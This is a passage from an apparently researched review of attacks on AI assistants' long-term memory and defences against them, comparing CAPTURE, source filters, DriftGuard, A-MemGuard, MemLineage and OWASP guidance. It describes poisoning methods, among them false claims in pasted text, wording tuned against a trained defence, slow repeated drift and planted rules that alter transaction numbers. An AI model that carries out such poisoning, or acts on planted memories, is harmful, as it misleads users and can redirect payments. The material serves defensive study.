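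Quarantined claims can't influence any answer. If further evidence supports a claim within 14 days, it moves into the appropriate layer; otherwise, the system drops it. Of the poisoning attempts that CAPTURE blocked, 58% were dropped this way. The time limit is inconvenient for people who rarely use the assistant. If someone's new preference is quarantined and they don't open the assistant again for three weeks, they would have to repeat it.

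Memory also can't change the assistant's fixed safety threshold. The system drafts eight answers, discards any whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and then weighs usefulness to the user against risk. When the team removed the threshold, the success rate of attacks meant to produce harmful answers rose from 8% to 23%. The share of genuine preference changes that the assistant followed also rose, by 4 percentage points, so the threshold blocks some real preferences too.

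CAPTURE adds about 2.5 seconds per turn compared with an assistant that has no memory, while a source filter adds about half a second. One second of CAPTURE's delay comes from an audit, which removes each memory the assistant cites and regenerates the answer to see whether that memory affected it.

### The 480 test episodes

The team generated 2,400 conversations, or episodes, for 480 simulated users and kept 480 of the episodes for testing. Some episodes contain genuine changes, and others contain sarcasm, typing errors or planted claims. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant stored the planted claim and a later answer followed it.

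| Method | Poisoning succeeded | Genuine changes followed | Sarcasm, errors or weak hints stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Replaces any belief that a new claim contradicts | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Source filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Standard network with the same training labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

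CAPTURE did better than the source filter on all three measures. The method that favours recent statements followed about three more of the test's 132 genuine changes than CAPTURE did, but it let in more than four times as many attacks.

Most of CAPTURE's advantage over the simple rules comes from its training examples. The standard network learned from the same labelled examples and could also quarantine claims and ask questions, but it had no layers. It came within 4.4 points of CAPTURE on poisoning and 1.4 points on genuine changes.

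False updates are probably rare in ordinary use, so missed changes would far outnumber successful attacks. Suppose an assistant meets 1,000 claims that contradict its memory, and ten of them are false. At the rates in the table, the source filter would accept two false claims and miss about 256 genuine changes. CAPTURE would accept about one and miss 163, and favouring recent statements would accept five and miss 142. Which system is best depends on how much more harm a false update does than a missed one. If a mistake affects only one answer, a user might reasonably prefer the system that favours recent statements.

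The absolute figures are unlikely to hold outside the benchmark, because language models wrote the episodes and the labels used to train CAPTURE came from the program that controlled the generation. When three people who hadn't helped build the benchmark judged 720 events, the program's labels matched their agreed judgement in 83.6% of cases.

### Pasted text

The source filter did well when the false claim arrived in a document, and badly when the user had pasted it into the conversation.

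| How the false claim arrived | Source filter | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|
| In a retrieved document | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| In a poisoned summary | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| In text pasted by the user | 43.6% | 17.5% |

In the pasted cases, the attacker wrote a claim in an outside document, and the user copied a passage containing it into the chat. Because the passage arrived on the user's channel, the filter wrongly labeled it as the user's own words.

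Pasted text is a serious weakness because people paste emails, articles and error messages into assistants all the time. Microsoft lists it as a route into memory, alongside the pre-filled links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, because people can be tricked into pasting prompts that someone else wrote. An app could perhaps label pasted text separately. But people also paste their own notes, and a filter that ignored all pasted text would miss any real changes of mind in those notes.

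CAPTURE handles pasted text better because it also compares the claim with the user's history. Pasted claims still account for about half of the attacks that succeed against it.

### Attackers who know the defence, and attackers from outside

The attacks so far came from the team's own generator and were not designed to exploit how CAPTURE works. The team then gave an attacker a copy of the trained system to use in choosing the wording most likely to be accepted. The attack success rate against CAPTURE more than doubled, from 11.5% to 24.7%. Against the source filter, it rose only from 20.0% to 22.1%, presumably because rewording a claim doesn't change its source.

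The 2.6-point difference between the two systems is well within the margin of error, so this test does not show that either is more secure against this attacker. CAPTURE is still better at following genuine changes, at 83.5% to 74.1%. The 24.7% figure may not be the worst case, because the attacker in the proof can choose the timing and channel of a false claim, and both were fixed in this test.

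The team also recruited 12 outsiders, including security researchers and experienced testers of AI systems, who wrote 240 attacks without seeing CAPTURE or its benchmark. These attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE, 26.3% against the source filter and 50.4% against the system that favours recent statements. The methods ranked in the same order as before, which suggests that CAPTURE hadn't merely learned to recognise the team's own attacks. For an attacker without a copy of the system, 18.3% is probably a better estimate of the success rate than 11.5%.

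### Tests on other people's data

CAPTURE might have learned patterns specific to the program that generated its episodes, so the team tested it, without further training, on another group's benchmark, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026). *HorizonBench* simulates six months of conversation for each of 360 users, whose preferences change after events such as a promotion or an illness.

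On HorizonBench, CAPTURE scored 0.78 for revising beliefs and 0.72 for resolving contradictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Favouring recent statements scored 0.79 and 0.58, and the source filter scored 0.57 and 0.50. HorizonBench contains no attacks, so trusting the latest statement does little harm, and CAPTURE has no lead on revising beliefs. CAPTURE was also disadvantaged because it couldn't ask questions. The source filter's low scores are harder to explain, since a filter that trusts the user should have little to reject in ordinary conversations.

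In a test with real people, 40 participants used an assistant without long-term memory for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. They labelled each preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or wrong. The team then replayed the conversations to every system, adding six attacks per person. Poisoning succeeded in 12% of cases against CAPTURE, 15% against the source filter and 43% against the system that favours recent statements. With so few people, the difference between 12% and 15% could easily be due to chance.

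These results are evidence that CAPTURE can follow preferences in new data, but weaker evidence that it is secure. The team itself wrote the attacks used in the replay. Whenever CAPTURE asked a question, it received the participant's stored label, so every answer was correct. Hossain and colleagues say the system only narrowly passed their test of external validity.

### When is it worth asking the user?

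Asking the user a question gives the system new information, so the limit on simple rules no longer applies. CAPTURE asks a question when the gate's probabilities are spread widely over the six actions. Without questions, the poisoning success rate rose by 5 points, and the share of genuine changes that the system followed fell by 3.6 points.

Suppose genuine and false claims are equally common and the system counts both kinds of mistake the same. Even the best rule without questions is then wrong in (1 − *d*)/2 of cases, or 35% when *d* is 0.3. Asking every time is better if

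cost of a question + chance of a wrong answer < (1 − *d*)/2,

with the cost measured as a fraction of the harm of one mistake. If a question costs a tenth of a mistake and users answer wrongly 8% of the time, the total is 0.18, and asking is clearly worthwhile. The calculation changes when false claims are rare. If only one claim in 100 is false, a system that accepts everything is wrong just 1% of the time. Asking about each claim then makes sense only if a false update does much more harm than an unnecessary question.

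The proof treats the user's answer as an independent check with a fixed error rate. The team admits that this is partly circular, because they define a genuine change partly by what the user confirms. In the main benchmark, stored answers were right 92% of the time, but they came from the simulation, not from people interrupted during a task.

Real users may answer less carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of permission requests, and that reviewing them can become habitual. Most of those requests were probably harmless, and approving a command isn't the same as confirming a preference. But if users approved 97% of true and false memory updates alike, the system couldn't use their answers to tell which updates were true.

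The number of questions also matters. In the replay, CAPTURE asked a question about 7% of the time. At that rate, someone who sends 20 messages a day would get about ten questions a week. None of the participants in *Before Bringing It Up* argued against being asked, but the study notes that this doesn't mean they want to confirm every use of a memory.

### Do other researchers agree?

Independent tests support the view that neither a claim's text nor its source is enough to tell a change of mind from a false update. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that nothing in their meaning distinguishes subtle false memories from legitimate ones. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested his own company's memory system. He added 360 plainly worded false statements, about 1.2% of the stored conversations, and its accuracy on questions about the user's past chats fell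 from 85% to 30%. The system's filter for malicious text blocked none of the false statements.

Karunanidhi's results also show a severe form of the trade-off. The system ranks memories partly by how trusted their source is. At the standard setting, this had no measurable effect on the attack, while a higher setting raised accuracy under attack to 47.5%. He then ran a test without an attack, storing the true answers as if they had come through an untrusted channel. At the higher setting, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the system no longer retrieved any true answers. An assistant that learns of a user's new job from a forwarded email could fail in the same way.

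A test on ordinary conversations can easily miss this drawback. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the side effects of several defences when nobody is attacking, and the source check had no detectable effect on accuracy. But the data had no source labels, so every message counted as the user's and the check had nothing to reject.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, disagrees with CAPTURE's basic approach and argues that a system shouldn't infer whether a claim is authentic, because an attacker can influence any evidence in the claim's content or history. His design labels each memory by its source when the system stores it, and anything derived from an untrusted memory inherits the label. An untrusted memory can't trigger a payment, for example, unless two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that specific payment.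 No attack in his benchmark succeeded on any of the eight models tested.

Louck's guarantee is stronger than anything CAPTURE offers, but it covers less. It assumes that the channel a claim arrives through reveals its true origin, which is false for pasted text. It also covers only actions with serious consequences. An untrusted memory may still influence ordinary answers, as long as the assistant shows where the memory came from, so the design wouldn't establish whether the user in the opening example really wants shorter answers. The two approaches seem compatible, since an assistant could infer style preferences and still require outside confirmation before it spends money.

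### Unstated changes and slow ones

The user had only hinted at most of the genuine changes that CAPTURE missed. HorizonBench consists largely of such cases, in which users mention a life event but don't say how it changed what they want. The best of 25 language models answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, where guessing would score 20%. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. On average, they scored only 2.7 points lower on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, so much of the difficulty has nothing to do with change.

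On 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations, then added one sentence in which the user plainly states the change. This raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. The result supports asking the user, because a good question would produce such a sentence. It also suggests why planted text is so effective, since one explicit false statement may outweigh months of indirect evidence.

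A system that guessed a new preference from the event alone would often be wrong. Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, asking them to rate six relevant preferences before and after an experience they had planned. Only 17.5% of the experiences were followed by a large change in two to five of the six ratings. Some of those changes may have been ordinary variation, because the estimate doesn't subtract how much people's ratings change without an event.

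Slow attacks, which assert a small change repeatedly over many turns, are even harder to detect. They made up 21% of the attacks that succeeded against CAPTURE. Hossain and colleagues say these attacks are hard to separate from gradual genuine change and don't claim to have solved the problem. They don't report what share of slow attacks succeeded, so the rate could be much higher than the overall success rate of 11.5%. The episodes also have only 12 to 20 turns, typically hours apart, which is probably too short to show how a memory would drift over months.

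CAPTURE's safeguards against sudden false claims may help less here because they treat repetition as evidence. A claim leaves quarantine when later evidence supports it, and a stable belief changes after several consistent statements. These are sensible tests of whether someone has changed, but a patient attacker can supply the same consistent statements. The more closely the attacker imitates a real change, the smaller *d* becomes, even for a system that reads the entire history.

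## Which safeguards limit drift in assistant memory?

A false memory causes harm only when the assistant retrieves and uses it, so a system that wrongly accepts a claim can still limit the harm later. Safeguards can act before the system stores a claim, while the claim is in storage, when the assistant retrieves it, or just before the assistant acts. The later safeguards have an advantage because they can take into account how the assistant intends to use the memory.

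### Before writing

Source labels, quarantine and questions to the user all act at this stage. A simpler option is to warn the model, in its standing instructions, not to save memories because outside content tells it to. Pulipaka and colleagues tested such warnings against their own attack, then adapted the attack to each warning. One warning was a plain instruction, and another came from an automated search that repeatedly rewrote the instruction to make it more resistant. The table shows the share of false preferences that each model stored.

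| Model | No warning | Plain warning | Refined warning | Refined warning, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95% | 1% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 87% | 6% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96% | 89% | 0.4% | 22% or 25% |

(The paper gives two figures for DeepSeek.) The plain warning stopped every attempt on Gemini but made almost no difference to the GPT models. The refined warning seemed to work until the attack was adapted to it. With the plain warning and markers around all outside text, Kimi stored only 3% of the false preferences, even under the adapted attack, but DeepSeek still stored 56%. A developer would have to test a warning on the exact model in use, and probably again after every model update.

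With both the plain and refined warnings, the models still saved what users directly asked them to save, but that is a rather easy test. A model that obeys the warning may also ignore accurate new information in outside content, such as an email confirming the user's new job.

A separate model can instead scan each document and remove hidden instructions before the assistant reads it. The best scanner that Pulipaka and colleagues tried scored above 0.96 out of 1 for locating these instructions. But like the activation probes, it would probably miss a plain false statement.

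### In storage

If an assistant overwrites old entries, it can't compare them with new ones or restore them. *Reglos* (2026) describes a personal memory system that never rewrites a stored fact. When users change their minds, the system marks the old fact as no longer valid and adds the new one. It links each fact to the messages it came from and records both when the fact holds and when the system learned it. If a user discovers that a pasted email was false, those links should make it possible to find everything the system learned from it.

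The system also rewrites the user's profile every night from the facts that are still valid, so errors should build up less than when a system summarises its own summaries.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of the whole memory at every change. To go back, a user describes the version they want, such as the one before a conversation about a trip to Paris, and the system searches short descriptions of all the changes for the best match. On a benchmark of long conversations, its first choice was right 20.5% of the time, and the right version was among its top five 38.9% of the time. Its first choice was right more often on another benchmark, though the paper gives two figures for this, 33.4% and 39.4%. With accuracy this low, the system should show the user a few candidates before it restores anything, particularly because it deletes all later versions after a rollback.

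Restoring an old copy still works much better than telling the model to forget. Su and colleagues tested three small models on questions about the earlier state. The models scored between 1% and 3% when only instructed to answer as if the later conversations had never happened, and between 31% and 39% after a rollback.

The main drawback of a full rollback is lost personalization. Suppose an assistant learns five correct facts a day and the user discovers a false entry 30 days after it was stored. Restoring the copy from before that entry also discards 150 correct facts. According to Su and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI, a service for developers, keeps a history of each memory and can restore one entry at a time. This would save the 150 facts, but it could leave other entries that the system derived from the false one. ChronoMem also isn't designed to reverse actions outside the memory,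 such as sending an invoice to the wrong address.

Slow drift is harder to roll back because there may be no single version at which the memory went wrong. The system needs an older copy that someone has checked, and that copy becomes less accurate as the person changes, just as an old face template does. One compromise is to limit total drift only where it matters most and leave the rest of the memory free to change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a framework called SSGM, which rejects any update that breaks rules its operator has set in advance, such as a rule that no update can remove the confirmation step for payments. The survey also notes that a planted memory looks like a normal write in one session and a normal read in another, so an audit has to cover several sessions to find it.

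Expiry forces an attacker to keep renewing false entries, as with the temporary data in Face ID. It also deletes true facts that rarely come up, including important ones such as a nut allergy that someone may mention only once.

### Comparing memories with each other

Some memories look harmless until the assistant applies them. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note to put urgent-looking emails first, which helps an attacker who sends a phishing message that looks urgent. Its defence retrieves several memories related to a request and has the model reason from each one separately. The system ignores a memory that leads to a conclusion unlike the others, stores the faulty reasoning as a "lesson", and checks later plans against that lesson.

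Wei and colleagues report that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure seems to describe the retrieval stage, where success against an agent for medical records fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Between 6% and 36% of those attacks still succeeded in the agent's final actions, depending on the set-up. On a question-answering agent, final success fell only from 28–54% to 18–43%. When there was no attack, the defence's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 14. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, which are far behind current models.

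The method needs several memories on the same subject. In one set-up, retrieving eight memories instead of two cut the attack's final success rate from 42% to 4%. But an assistant usually has only one note of Anna's address, so there is nothing to compare it with. An adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, skips the check when there is only one record. Comparison also fails once most entries are false, and attackers with write access can forge source labels, as Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*.

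A patient attacker can try to build the majority of entries that this kind of check relies on. The check also probably favours outdated preferences, because a genuine change of mind starts as a single entry that disagrees with all the older ones.

*MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, describes a system that checks the metadata of a whole batch of entries (information about the entries, as opposed to their text) for signs of coordination. Deshmukh and Das argue that coordinated attacks can be detected this way. An attacker who adds one plausible entry a week through an ordinary channel might leave much less of a trace.

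### Testing what a memory changes

The most direct way to find out whether a memory is harmful is to run the task with and without it. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that retrieves five memories while booking a flight. One that looks routine directs the payment to an attacker, while another that looks suspicious has no effect. A filter for unusual wording would pick the wrong memory, but rerunning the task with each memory altered in turn identifies the cause.

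CAPTURE's audit does something similar for each answer, but rerunning a long task once for every memory would take too long. Pan and colleagues' system, DriftGuard, does the reruns in advance and trains a model to predict their results.

During training, the agent stops before each action and continues twice from the same point. In one run, all its memories stay as they are. In the other, a language model has rewritten one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the harmless facts. DriftGuard then records whether the rewrite had any of four effects:

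- It changed the agent's next action, such as which tool the agent used or what details it entered.
- It stopped an attack that had otherwise succeeded.
- It stopped the agent from breaking a rule.
- It let the agent complete a task that had otherwise failed.

DriftGuard repeats each pair of runs three times and takes the majority result for each effect. A model with 7 billion parameters then learns to estimate the probability of each effect from what the agent knows before it acts, namely the request, the steps so far and the retrieved memories. In use, the risk of a memory is the highest of the four estimates:

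risk = max(*p*action, *p*attack, *p*rule, *p*task).

If the risk reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent uses it. Without the record of earlier steps, the predictions were clearly worse on all three detection benchmarks, which fits the idea that the same note can be harmless in one task and harmful in another.

### How well DriftGuard worked

The detection tests used poisoned memories from three benchmarks, covering medical records, driving plans and a mixture of six attack types. The agents ran on Gemma 4 12B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna. At a fixed false alarm rate of 10%, DriftGuard found between 48% and 73% of the harmful memories. The best alternative was Claude Opus 5, which judged the memories after seeing labelled examples and found between 33% and 56%.

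Harmful memories were rare, so most alarms would be false. On the mixed benchmark with GPT-5.6 Luna, about 41 in every 1,000 retrieved memories were harmful. At these rates, DriftGuard would flag about 23 of those 41, along with 96 harmless ones. A false alarm does less damage here than in a system that deletes what it flags, because a good rewrite keeps the useful part of the memory. But when Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold until DriftGuard rewrote nearly everything, the agents completed far fewer tasks.

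They also tested it as a live defence against three attacks on three further benchmarks. One attack added explicit instructions to memories, another planted fake records of past successes, and the third planted memories that stayed dormant until a particular subject came up. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of attack and benchmark.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Added time per task |
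|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20–77% | 12–60% | None |
| SMSR, which reruns the agent with altered sets of memories | 15–53% | 24–61% | 17.2 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judging each memory | 9–20% | 39–62% | 8.5 seconds |
| A-MemGuard (adapted) | 7–14% | 43–64% | 6.2 seconds |
| DriftGuard | 3–6% | 53–77% | 1.5 seconds |

DriftGuard had the best results in all nine combinations. Rewriting took about 80% of the time it added, and comparing live runs directly would have taken roughly 20 times as long. In one example, a planted rule changed the last character of a transaction number, and three of the four retrieved memories contained the rule. SMSR and the GPT-5.6 Sol auditor both let the agent use the wrong number. DriftGuard flagged all three memories and the agent used the correct number, so DriftGuard can work even when most of the retrieved memories are false.

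Pan and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about DriftGuard, and they warn that it may not work against new kinds of attack. This is a serious gap, given how quickly the refined warning failed on Kimi once the attack had adapted. The completion figures also come from tasks under attack, so they don't measure how much personalization the rewriting would remove in ordinary use.

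The rewriting step is instructed to preserve harmless facts, so it may keep a false address that has no suspicious instruction attached.

DriftGuard is also less relevant to slow changes than its name suggests. Pan and colleagues use "memory drift" for any harmful change a memory causes in the agent's behaviour, and the memories in their live tests were harmful from the start. If 50 small entries have each pushed the assistant slightly towards less checking, rewriting any one of them may change nothing, in which case DriftGuard would learn to treat all 50 as safe.

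### Permissions that memory can't change

The notes that together let an assistant spend £199 without asking are dangerous only if memory determines what the assistant may spend. If the payment tool requires approval for anything over £20, the purchase will still need approval, however the notes got into memory. In the routine-chat tests by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, the agent could edit its own standing instructions and tool settings.

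A system can restrict what each memory may justify, as Louck's design does. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) cryptographically signs every entry to show who wrote it, and keeps the entries in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. It also records which earlier memories influenced each new one, so that later summaries based on untrusted memories are labeled untrusted too.

In the tests, this was the only set-up that reduced the success of all three kinds of attack to zero, and it added less than a millisecond per operation. However, the tests used a simplified environment that isolates the mechanism, so the results may not carry over fully to real assistants. The guarantee also depends on the system's estimate of how strongly an earlier memory influenced a new one. If that estimate falls below a threshold, the new memory can lose the untrusted label.

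Fixed permissions seem the most reliable protection against slow drift, because they don't require the system to recognise it. However, they interrupt the user whenever a legitimate request falls outside the limits, such as paying a supplier whose new bank details arrived by email. Like Louck's design, they also leave ordinary answers unprotected.

### What OWASP's guidance covers

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, includes memory poisoning in its list for AI agents as ASI06. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security company's summary of that entry, names slow drift through repeated small changes as one form of the problem. It recommends combining several safeguards: checking content before storing it, keeping different users' memories apart, scoring entries by source, letting unverified entries fade, and having a person review high-risk uses of memory.

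OWASP also has a software project called Agent Memory Guard. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, it enforces rules on reading and writing, looks for injected instructions, and saves snapshots for rollback. It also computes a digital fingerprint of the memory, which changes if anyone alters the stored data. The fingerprint could reveal direct tampering like the tampering researchers demonstrated on Meta's Muse, but it can't identify a false entry that the assistant itself wrote in the normal way, because that entry counts as a legitimate change.

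### What ChatGPT users can see and undo

According to AI Toolbox, a guide checked against OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, ask ChatGPT not to mention something again, delete everything, or switch memory off. Personalized replies can also show their sources. Not every account has all these controls. ChatGPT's settings have also offered a history of saved memories, from which users can restore an earlier version by date.

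The summary may omit details that memory can use, so a false entry could affect answers without appearing there. Opening an unfamiliar document is safer in a temporary chat, which never adds to memory. The chat can still use existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalized option before the first message.

Deleting a false memory can take more than one step. OpenAI distinguishes saved memories, which stay until the user deletes them, from details that ChatGPT picks up from past chats, which can change over time. A planted saved memory remains if the user only deletes the chat it came from or switches saved memories off. If the user switches off the use of past chats, OpenAI says it schedules the information remembered from them for deletion within 30 days, although the chats themselves remain. It may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

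### Would users notice a slow change?

All these controls depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. A list of memories shows entries one at a time, so a user who reads it can miss gradual drift, just as an update rule that checks each step separately can. The source links under a reply help only if the reply looks odd enough for the user to open them.

The human check by Xu and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. The judges examined each edit more closely than most people would read an assistant's notes, and they may well have been right that many of the flagged edits were minor. But gradual drift consists of edits that look minor, and the study didn't test whether anyone would notice the combined effect of a month of them.

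Comparing the current memory with a copy from six months ago would make the total change easier to see. The user might find that "asks before every payment" has become "handles routine payments alone". The comparison would also list many genuine changes, and the user may not remember whether they asked for a given one. A link from each entry to its original message, as in *Reglos*, would let them check.
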